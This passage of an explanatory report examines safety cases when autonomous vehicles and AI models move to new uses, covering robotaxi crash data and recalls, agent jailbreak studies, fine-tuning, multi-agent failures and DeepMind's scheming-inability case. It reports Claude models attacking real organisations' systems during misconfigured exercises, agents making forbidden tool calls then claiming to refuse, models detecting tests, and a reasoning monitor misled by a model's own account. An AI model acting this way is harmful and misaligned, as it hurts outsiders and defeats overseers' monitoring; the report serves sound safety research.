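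The safe state after a fault depends on where the vehicle is operating. If a sensor on the right-hand side fails, a highway truck can slow down and stop on the shoulder, where the main remaining danger is being hit by another vehicle. If an Army truck with the same fault stops on a narrow supply road, it might block the vehicles behind it and leave their crews exposed to fire, so continuing slowly under remote control could be safer. When that truck reaches camp, with soldiers walking around it, stopping is again the better choice.

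A safety case for the highway truck can therefore make the fairly simple claim that the truck always stops after a serious fault. The military case has to compare the danger of stopping with the danger of continuing, and which is greater may change during a single journey. It also has to account for a greater need for remote control on a mission where remote control is less reliable, since Wendel listed poor communications among the conditions these vehicles would face.

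Kodiak lets the mission commander configure how the vehicle responds to faults. This puts the choice with someone who knows the situation, much as the British military lets an accountable commander weigh risk against purpose. The drawback is that engineers have to check many more combinations of settings. If there were ten kinds of fault, and a commander could choose to stop, slow down or continue for each, there would be 59,049 combinations. A few tested presets would probably be safer than letting the commander set every response freely.

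Kodiak also makes bolder claims about how well its system transfers. Its *Dual-Use Tech Accelerates Military Autonomy Deployment* advertises a move from highway to off-road driving "in two weeks". Engineers mapped the route by driving it manually, had the software driving it in simulation a week later, and taught the system what to treat as lane lines on a dirt track. So they changed part of the software as well as its surroundings.

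Getting a system to work in two weeks is impressive, but two weeks is far too short to show how often it fails. Even a truck that drove day and night at 20 mph would cover only about 6,700 miles in that time. If it had no failures, its true failure rate could still be as high as one every 2,200 miles, by the rule of thumb.

Kodiak adds that it uses everything it learned from over 500,000 commercial miles to improve the military system. This is plausible, since a better pedestrian detector is useful almost anywhere, but miles that improve the software don't necessarily test it for military use. The highway miles provide little evidence about how it handles tree trunks hidden in grass or oncoming traffic on a single-lane track, both of which Wendel mentioned as military problems. Off-road driving might do more for the highway system, as Kodiak argues, because vibration and dust test its hardware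 severely, but it would not replace experience of merging at 65 mph.

### Tesla and the missing driver

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human driver watches. In June 2025 it began a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, using a version of that software. At first an employee sat in the front passenger seat, but in January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides without one. By November 2026, Kothari counted Tesla among the few companies offering driverless paid rides in the US. Electrek reported that in May Tesla still had no permission to test without a safety driver in California.

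Tesla has billions of miles of experience with the supervised system. In late 2025 the company claimed that cars using it had about one-seventh as many major collisions per mile as the US average. Even if that comparison is fair, it measures how safely the software and a human driver work together.

Let *e* be the rate at which the software makes errors that would cause a crash, and *c* the share of those errors that the driver catches. Then:

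crash rate with a driver = *e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose supervised cars crash once per million miles. The software might make a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, with drivers catching 99% of these errors, or every 500,000 miles, with drivers catching half. Without drivers, the cars would crash 100 times as often in the first case but only twice as often in the second. A company that counts only crashes cannot tell which case it is in, however many supervised miles it records.

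The driver also affects the operating domain. People tend to take over in bad weather or at junctions they distrust, so the software's miles are probably easier than average. A robotaxi company has to decide for itself where and when the software drives. Tesla could make the new job easier by restricting the service to streets it knows well, and it began with a small part of Austin. The driverless cars may therefore face simpler roads than the supervised ones, but showing this would require separate evidence.

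The quality of human supervision also varies. Maxwell recalls that in 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona while its safety operator was watching a television show on her phone. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after NHTSA concluded that the controls for keeping drivers attentive could be inadequate. A driver who has seen the software succeed for months may stop watching closely. Removing a bored supervisor reduces safety less than removing an alert one, and it ends the false comfort of having somebody nominally in charge, but it doesn't make the software's errors less frequent.

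In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes in which Tesla's supervised system had been operating in sun glare, fog or dust. The following May, before the Austin launch, it asked Tesla how the robotaxis would cope with such conditions. This was a good question to ask about the change of use, because the driver had been the fallback when conditions obscured the cameras' view.

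To learn what the software would do alone, engineers need to study each time a driver took over and work out what would have happened otherwise. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, published an example in 2020 that covered 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in the Phoenix area and 65,000 without. The cars had 18 actual collisions or other contacts. Engineers simulated what would have happened if the safety drivers had not intervened and found another 29, so counting only the actual contacts would have left out most of the total. The simulated contacts depend on assumptions about how other people would have reacted, but including them gives evidence much closer to what a driverless service needs.

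### Crash data for a use that has just begun

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes involving its Austin robotaxis. One press estimate put their mileage at roughly 800,000, which works out to about one crash every 57,000 miles. Allowing only for chance, the underlying rate could be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000.

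These figures cannot be reliably compared with the average driver's record, although they look poor beside it. Companies have to report low-speed bumps that most drivers would never mention to the police. The mileage was an estimate, and Tesla withheld its descriptions of what happened. It is also unclear how well the figures represent driverless operation, since an employee was on board for nearly all of those miles. The employee sat in the passenger seat and could stop the car but not easily steer it, so this arrangement differed from both the supervised cars and the empty ones.

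Tesla's robotaxi crash count is also not directly comparable with its driver-assistance count, because federal rules set a much lower reporting threshold for driverless systems. For driver assistance, they require reports mainly of serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. A company that moved its software from driver assistance to driverless would probably report more crashes per mile even if the driving stayed the same.

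The official reports can also omit the fact that matters most for a safety case, which is whether the vehicle was within its operating domain. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) reproduces a report about a Nuro vehicle that was stationary at a junction when it and a passenger car collided. The public version includes the clear weather and the absence of injuries, but the entry on the operating domain is blacked out as confidential. Readers therefore can't tell whether the crash happened outside the domain, which would suggest that the limits failed, or inside it, which would be evidence against the claim that the vehicle is safe there.

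Time is a bigger obstacle than secrecy. The table lists how long a fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would have to drive without a single such crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The calculation uses the rule of thumb and round figures for human drivers.

| Outcome | Assumed human rate | Clean miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
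| Crash with any injury | 4 per million miles | 750,000 | 75 days |
| Crash with a serious injury | 1 per 5 million miles | 15 million | About 4 years |
| Death | 1 per 100 million miles | 300 million | About 82 years |

One crash would raise the required mileage by more than half. The calculation also assumes that the software and streets stay the same for the whole period, whether four years or 82, which no developer would want.

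Crash data from a fleet the size of Nuro's can therefore show within months whether it is causing far too many minor injuries, but they can't show whether it kills fewer people than human drivers do. A fleet of 35,000 cars would drive 300 million miles in about three months. By then, though, the public would already be taking the risk that the data are meant to measure, so the decision to start has to depend on other evidence, such as closed-course tests, simulation and near misses.

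### How Waymo enters a new city

Waymo is the best-documented case of a gradual change of use because it has extended the same service many times. It now operates about 4,000 vehicles in more than a dozen metropolitan areas, according to Maxwell.

Waymo usually begins in a new city with a trained specialist behind the wheel. It then sends cars out with no driver, carries its own employees and finally admits the public. In 2025 Waymo said that it compares the software's performance in each new city with a proven baseline, looks for local differences and adjusts the software where necessary. It also said that it was finding fewer of these differences over time. A safety case could test that claim. If the tenth city required as many adjustments as the second, the record from earlier cities would be a poor guide to the software's performance in the eleventh.

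New software has to pass a separate review. A 2025 paper by Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo describes criteria for approving a release, which include the predicted risk of collisions, obedience to traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and how often the car gets in other people's way. Several criteria are useful when the domain changes, because a car can avoid collisions in a new city and still block its ambulances. Prediction is the weak point, because a company can estimate collision risk only for situations it has thought to simulate or has already encountered.

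Zoox, which Amazon owns, cannot follow this route because its robotaxi has no steering wheel, so nobody can sit in it and correct its mistakes. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reports that the company relied more on analysis and simulation, and combined them with track and road tests into a single measure of total risk. Waymo had driven millions of supervised miles before its driverless launch. Supervised driving gives Waymo experience on real streets, but its engineers have to account for the supervisor's help. Zoox avoids that problem but relies more on its simulator being accurate. Either company needs to do the fresh analysis that UL 4600 requires when it moves to a new city.

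### Waymo's crash comparisons

The most detailed published comparison of driverless and human crashes covers 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo vehicles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, compared the vehicles' crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. They adjusted the human figures for where in each area Waymo drives and for injury crashes not reported to the police.

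They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less common, though the data were consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 39% to 99%.

Insurance records also support the broad result. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from the insurer's data on human drivers. Injury claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police, so an error in the adjustment for unreported crashes could not explain both findings. However, Waymo took part in both studies and chose the cities and hours in which it drove.

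This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets in those studies, but weaker evidence about the cities Waymo enters next. Phoenix and San Francisco supplied most of the miles, so a serious problem in a small new market could have little effect on the average. And because the main study compares driving on surface streets, it contains almost nothing about merging at high speed or what happens when a car stops on a freeway.

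A company that has succeeded in several American cities has some reason to expect success in another, because junctions, cyclists and parked vans are much alike across them. If success elsewhere never counted as evidence, companies could never expand. The case for expecting success is weakest for conditions the earlier cities lacked, so years of driving in Phoenix are little help with snow.

### What the recalls exposed

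Waymo's recalls show situations that its release process missed. Under US law, a company that fixes a safety defect with a software update has to file a recall, even if no car goes back to a workshop.

| Recall | Cars | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup, which a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole that stood at road level in an alley |
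| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove past school buses that had stopped for children |

The first recall is a reason for caution when counting a fleet's miles. Both cars misjudged the pickup within minutes of each other because they ran the same software. Unlike a hundred human drivers, who would each judge an odd sight slightly differently, a hundred identical cars may all be wrong. If a new domain contains something the software misreads, every car in the fleet can repeat the mistake until engineers notice.

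The school bus recall is the one most closely linked to expansion into new cities. In September 2025 somebody filmed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, where Waymo had opened its public service that summer. The school district in Austin, another city Waymo had recently added, reported about 20 similar violations during the school year. Waymo updated the software in November, but the district reported more violations afterwards.

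A change of use can reveal an old weakness as well as create a new one. Part of the explanation may be that school buses were more common in the new cities, so the old record overstated how safe the cars were. But Austin's buses also carry cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally, so the same fault might have existed in earlier cities, where fewer people could count it.

Recall counts are a poor way to rank companies, because a company that looks hard for defects and reports them promptly will have more recalls than one that doesn't. These four recalls don't overturn the injury comparisons, which include driving from before several of the fixes, but they show that a fleet with a low average crash rate can still make a specific, repeatable error.

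Freeways were a harder test of the staged approach. Waymo began driverless freeway trips for employees around Phoenix in January 2024 and opened freeway trips to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area in November 2025. Despite this cautious interval of nearly two years, the company later took its robotaxis off freeways because some had entered construction zones, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*.

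Even a long trial can undersample freeway construction zones. If they made up one freeway scenario in 10,000 during testing and one in 500 after the service expanded, the frequency-ratio bound would be 20 times higher. Errors there also have worse consequences than on a city street, because workers may be standing a few feet from fast traffic and a car that fails to interpret the scene can't simply stop in its lane.

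Waymo responded by restricting the context, one of the repairs that Kelly and McDermid list for a damaged safety argument. It could do this at short notice because it controls where every car goes. A maker that had sold the same software to private owners would have had to send out an update and hope that they installed it.

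## Experiments: AI models tested for one use and put to another

Researchers can study how a new use affects an AI model by giving identical copies of it the old job and the new one many times and comparing the results. Waymo can't compare driving with and without freeways this closely, because it can't send the same cars through the same months twice.

Most of these experiments use large language models, which respond to text with text. Developers train the models to refuse harmful requests, and a common measure of safety is the share of these requests that a model refuses. Researchers have tested whether models that score well still do so when they operate software, when a company trains them for a specialized field, and when they work in a team.

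### From chat to action

A language model becomes an *agent* when software lets it act, for example by clicking through websites or making *tool calls* (commands that another program carries out). A chat model that complies with a scammer's request can draft a scam email, but an agent can also send it.

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*. They wrote 100 harmful tasks for an agent with a web browser and paired each with a similar chat request. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat but attempted 74% of the tasks in the browser. Agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 still mostly refused, attempting 11% and 10% of the tasks.

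Agents read much longer inputs than chat models do, so Kumar and colleagues checked whether the extra length made models more likely to comply. They pasted a long Wikipedia page before each chat request, and of the eight models only Gemini 1.5 complied more often. They also found agents that apologised, wrote that they could not help, and then carried on with the task. A test that looked only for apologies would count these responses as refusals.

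The gap persists in newer models. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a web agent that failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although its underlying model refused all of them in chat. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, access to imitation databases in fields such as pharmaceuticals and law. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in their final message. For example, a model could retrieve patient records and then tell the user that data protection rules prevented it from helping.

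When the models were told to check that each action was authorised, the problem still occurred 219 times in roughly 4,500 runs, or about one in 20. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data, but the models attempted those calls just as often. A safety case could therefore rely on the software to block forbidden calls, but not to discourage the models from attempting them.

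The most useful figure for anyone hoping to reuse chat results is how often a model with tools acts unsafely on a request it refused in chat. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured this for five openly available models, using requests in finance, healthcare, education and law.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
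|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama have almost the same chat score, but Qwen's refusals failed more than twice as often as Llama's. A buyer who compared only their chat scores would miss this difference.

Command R's low figure offers limited reassurance because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. A later version that used tools more readily could be more useful and also more dangerous.

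Gupta and colleagues reworded the requests to name specific tools, so some of the gap may come from the wording. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, kept the user's request identical and still found a large drop in refusals. A small Llama 3.1 model refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% as an agent.

Pan and colleagues then added the parts of an agent's input one at a time to find the cause. The tool specification, a block of structured code listing each tool's name and inputs, had the largest effect. They measured how well a signal inside the model separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 in chat and 0.74 with the tool specifications. When they rewrote the same specifications as plain text, the score rose to 0.89.

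Pan and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to associate the code format with taking action. If so, the old safety results depended on an assumption about formatting that few reviewers would think to write down. They also built a safeguard that judges the plain-text version of each request before the agent acts. Across four models, it raised the average refusal rate from 24% to 71%, so it still let through more than a quarter of the harmful requests.

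### Where refusals survived

Some models still refuse harmful requests when used as agents, at least under ordinary conditions. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models on 50 requests to make a chemical more harmful. The models ran in five *harnesses* for chemistry and biology research. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and controls the order of its steps.

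The table gives the change in the share of requests that produced a harmful answer, compared with the same model on its own. In the direct test, Lee and colleagues made each request three times and counted it if any answer was harmful. In the adaptive attack, a program kept rewording the request in response to the model's answers.

| Model | Change with direct requests, across five harnesses | Change under the adaptive attack |
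|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to +70 points | −20 to +20 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 to +46 points | +36 to +58 points |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −2 to +18 points | +18 to +56 points |
| GPT-6-Luna | −2 to 0 points | +6 to +28 points |

No harness made GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four models, give more harmful answers to direct requests. One harness, STELLA, did not increase the rate of harmful answers to these requests for any model. Another, DrugAgent, raised GPT-5.2's rate from 2% to 72%. The result depends on the combination of model and harness, so you could not predict it from the record of either one alone.

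The adaptive attack is a reason for caution about the good results. It succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-6-Luna alone, but on 8% to 30% once the model was in a harness. Evidence from the direct test might support a claim about careless users, but not about determined attackers.

The test also has only 50 requests, so each is worth two percentage points, and a change of two or four points could easily be chance. By the rule of thumb for failure-free trials, a true failure rate of 6% would be plausible even after a perfect score. Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once because of its cost.

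The paper recommends testing the complete agent, and testing it again whenever its model, instructions, tools or control software change. This is sound advice, but the number of tests grows quickly. The paper's own study needed 80 combinations of model, harness and style of request to cover one kind of harm in one scientific field.

### From general to specialised

Companies often adapt a general model to a field by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the system as well as its use, much as the cargo box changed the crop drone.

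Fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can make it less safe. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on ordinary collections of instructions and answers. They first removed 1,902 safety-related examples from one collection, leaving about 50,000. The fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests more often than the original.

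A later experiment, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), helps explain why fine-tuning can make a model less safe. It compares training on answers written by people with training on the model's own answers to the same questions. Training on the model's own answers reduced safety far less, and on one dataset it slightly improved safety at first. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from learning new content, not from retraining itself. This is a problem for specialisation, because a hospital, for example, fine-tunes a model to teach it something new.

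Medicine provides the most direct evidence. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests models in Japanese with medical conversations that push towards harmful answers over several turns. It compares two general Qwen3 models with medical versions made from them:

- **The smaller model (8B)** scored 5.60 for safety before medical training and 4.50 after it.
- **The larger model (32B)** fell from 6.40 to 4.85.

The safest commercial models stayed above 9. The medical version of the larger model was less safe than the general version of the smaller one, so the larger size did not make up for the loss of safety.

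A general model can be adapted for medicine without becoming less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares five families of medical models with their general counterparts. Safety fell in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, consistently improved in UltraMedical, and depended on model size in MedGemma. The comparison does not establish which of the developers' choices led to UltraMedical's improvement.

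Safety also depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of examples changes the model. In *DataRx* (2026), a higher rate generally made models better at their new task, which gives companies a reason to use one, but it can also make them less safe. Mistral, which started with the weakest safety training, lost a good deal of safety even at the low rate that Qi and colleagues had used.

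A specialised model does not have to refuse everything its general version refused. A question about a lethal dose may be routine from a hospital pharmacist, though it may be alarming from a stranger. A company therefore has to decide which requests the model should refuse in its new use before it can tell whether a lower score is a fault.

### From one agent to many

A company can also keep the same model and change the system around it. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked one agent, and then a team of nine identical agents, to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, one agent acted as project manager and divided the work among eight programmer agents.

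The instructions contained two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No software could meet both, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice. In the 100 test cases, 28 patients had sepsis, and the software had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so the average would be at least $1,445 even if the software never treated a healthy patient.

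Teams of agents chose to sacrifice more patients than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The order reversed in a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A developer who tested Mythos Preview only on the news task would have concluded that it was safe to use in teams.

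Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which everyone in a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice missed patients or try to fix the fault. Differences in these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents. An AI model identified the behaviours by reading the transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgments. The explanation fits the news task less well.

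Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the project manager write a safety specification. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to roughly the single agent's level or slightly above it. Part of the improvement came from the specification making agents more cautious, which also means they treat more healthy patients and spend more.

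The agents in those teams all worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares two other arrangements: one where each person has their own agent and the agents compete for something they share, and one where a single coordinator serves everyone. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the paper's four simulated settings, where the separate agents could message each other.

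| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

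In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did. Some of these requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The message with the request nearly always went to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had the message in view when it placed the order only 47% to 67% of the time.

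The remedies were specific to each setting. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 cases with this rule, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% of those rerun without it. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents often gave an urgent patient a later appointment instead of moving a routine one. Clearer instructions raised the team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's original score, though the coordinator might also have improved with them.

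The coordinator also had the advantage of seeing every request at once. That makes it a good benchmark but not always a realistic alternative, since strangers sharing a booking system may never agree to use one agent. Most of these failures resulted in poor service rather than harm, but they matter for safety when the missed request is about medicine or the shared resource is a doctor's time.

Identical agents can also fail without communicating with each other. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports an experiment in which travellers all received the same warning about a road. The agents kept avoiding it, even though it was the less crowded one. Of the 240 people in the study, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, and none of the agents did. Avoiding a road after a warning is reasonable for one driver, so a test of a single agent would probably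 not reveal the problem. The same weakness led two Waymo cars to hit the same pickup.

### When the simulation was real

Experimenters have to know what setting they have put a model in. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed that it had been wrong about the setting. Its September 2026 assessment added a fourth incident.

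All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a fictional scenario and stated that the model had no internet access. A configuration error gave it access, and Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released versions.

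The exercise was acceptable only because every computer the model could reach was supposed to be part of it. Once that was false, behaviour that would have scored well in the exercise harmed outsiders. Nobody had decided to change how the model was used. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had a different origin, because its testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

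In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for simulated ones. By September it considered this explanation too lenient on the models, concluding that they had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the internet was real and had pursued the task recklessly when doing so could cause harm.

The models differed in ways that matter for a safety argument. Claude Mythos 5 carried on when Anthropic reran the situation with clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised its mistake, but kept going in most reruns. Correcting the false statement in the instructions might therefore have prevented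 some of the harm, but probably not all.

Anthropic did not find a single cause. One possibility is that developers train models largely in simulated environments, so a model that is unsure where it is may lean towards concluding that nothing is real, which is usually correct in training. If so, an assumption from training became dangerous in a new setting, as happened with the Patriot battery's clock.

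The mistake could also spread to the safeguards. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. A monitor that relies on the model's description of its surroundings is not an independent backup. Ariane 5's second guidance unit was not one either, for much the same reason.

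Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It has since added monitors that halt a test if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, instead of trusting that the partner set up the exercise correctly.

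### What limits these results

Most of these experiments use artificial tasks, partly because realistic ones could hurt people. Kumar and colleagues used imitation websites for most of their tasks, and Srinivasan and colleagues set goals that could not all be met. Such tests can measure how often a model fails on a certain kind of request, but not how often people make that request, so they can't give a failure rate for real use.

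AI models also do much of the scoring. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge whether a chemistry answer was harmful, and no chemist checked whether the proposed reactions would work. Some answers counted as failures may therefore have been useless to someone trying to make a poison. The fine-tuning studies have narrower limitations. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), for instance, covers only a few models, one fine-tuning method and English.

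Many of the models are old or small, especially in the studies that look inside them, because researchers need models whose weights they can download. GPT-6-Luna's results with direct requests are some evidence that newer models have fixed the problem, but capability alone is a poor guide to whether safety will carry over, since the most capable model in the sepsis experiment had the largest gap.

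Models can notice when they are being tested, and this is the hardest limitation to correct for. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, making the results too reassuring. It might also behave worse if it reasons that nobody can get hurt. Anthropic met this second problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as an actual simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. But the newer models did this only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was fake, so it is hard to know how often they would do the same to a real target.

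Comparing an old use with a new one does not cancel out this effect. An imitation website may be easier to recognise as a test than a single chat message, so part of the measured difference could reflect how obvious each test was. Collecting more of the same tests would not help either, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could keep passing them and still behave badly in real use.

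## Safety cases for general AI models

A researcher decides when a model's use changes in an experiment, but users decide after release. On the same day, someone might ask a general model to polish a cover letter, explain a rash, and pay her bills from her bank account. Each task has different hazards, and nobody tells the developer when she switches.

A safety case has to state the use it covers. The developer of a general model can try to write an argument that holds for every use, leave each customer to write a narrower one, or limit what people may do with the model.

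### Defining the scope

Buhl and colleagues define the operational context of a general AI model broadly, as the setting in which people use it. Its main elements are who can access the model and how, such as through an online service or by downloading it.

They would have the developer list in advance which later changes the safety case covers and which would require an updated one. The scope should also include a time limit and any excluded uses, such as medical diagnosis, and the developer may have to explain how it will prevent those uses. Their sample case leaves room for a year of expected improvements in prompts and the software around the model. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer needs a new case.

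This definition of scope captures changes in access but may miss changes in how people use that access. The woman with the cover letter and the bank account is the same user of the same service, so the safety argument has to hold for both tasks.

That is easier if the argument concerns only catastrophes. One objective in the sample case treats a risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. By the rule of thumb for failure-free trials, developers would need 30 million years without such an event to rule out that risk from the record alone. They therefore need an argument about what the model can do, or about what would stop it from causing such an event.

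### Keeping the argument up to date

Aircraft software stays fixed after certification, but developers keep retraining AI models and giving them new tools. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which reviews 112 studies, concludes that such changes invalidate static evidence. It describes an earlier proposal for "dynamic" safety cases, which rely on safety performance indicators like those in UL 4600. When an indicator crosses its threshold or part of the system changes, software identifies the claims that need attention, and people revise the argument.

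Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a more detailed version. Each piece of evidence has an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, such as the model, its instructions, its tools and its permissions. The effect of a change depends on its size and on how much the evidence relies on the component:

| How much the evidence relies on the component | Very small change | Minor change | Major change |
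|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review it | Repeat the test | Evidence is invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review it | Repeat the test |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review it |

Srivastava's invented example is an agent that issues refunds for a shop. None of 60 attempts to force a refund above the permitted limit succeeds, which puts an upper bound of 6% on the success rate of such attempts. That evidence depends critically on the model, so a major model update invalidates it, and the claim it supports returns to "unresolved". The shop would then have to review its permission to run the agent. A drill that tests how quickly staff notice a problem doesn't depend on the model, so its result remains valid.

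Now suppose the shop starts selling medicines without changing the agent. The agent used to get complaints about torn shirts, but a customer might now be describing an overdose. Each record includes the conditions that the shop tested, but only changes to components trigger a review. The register therefore won't flag the new products unless somebody records them as a change to the agent's data or workflow. Jaradat and Graydon's version checker has the same weakness. Srivastava also acknowledges that many small changes could add up unnoticed, and nobody has tested the method on a real system.

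In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who are from the University of York like Kelly and McDermid, make a more basic criticism of AI safety cases. They object that AI researchers concentrate on the moment of deployment. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it passed its final tests.

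This advice is useful for open-ended models because some design decisions hold across many uses. If a developer trains a model on data that excludes detailed instructions for making nerve agents, the model will be less useful to a poisoner in any job. But a design decision made years earlier can't specify how the shop's agent should respond to an overdose.

### Arguing from inability

An inability argument applies to every use of a model. A model that can't design a nerve agent can't design one for a student, a drug company or a terrorist. The developer also doesn't have to prove anything about the model's goals, which would be much harder.

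Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind considered the possibility that the model was *misaligned*, pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It argued that such a model could cause severe harm only if it could understand its own situation and hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans could. Tests suggested that Gemini could not do both.

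*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that the safety case did not clearly define the model's use. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. If Google moved the model from summarising research papers to editing Android's update software, the term "internal deployment" would still apply.

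They also challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Nobody hid anything, but a single bad change was enough because it went through a trusted channel. Their second example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

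The CrowdStrike outage shows how a change of use can make an inability argument insufficient even when the model's capabilities stay the same. A model's ordinary mistakes do little damage when it summarises papers but could be disastrous in update software. The argument still supports the claim that the model can't scheme successfully, but that claim no longer covers the main hazard.

A new use can also reveal capabilities that the tests missed. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. A person who asks once will probably get nothing useful, but an agent that can check its own results and make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

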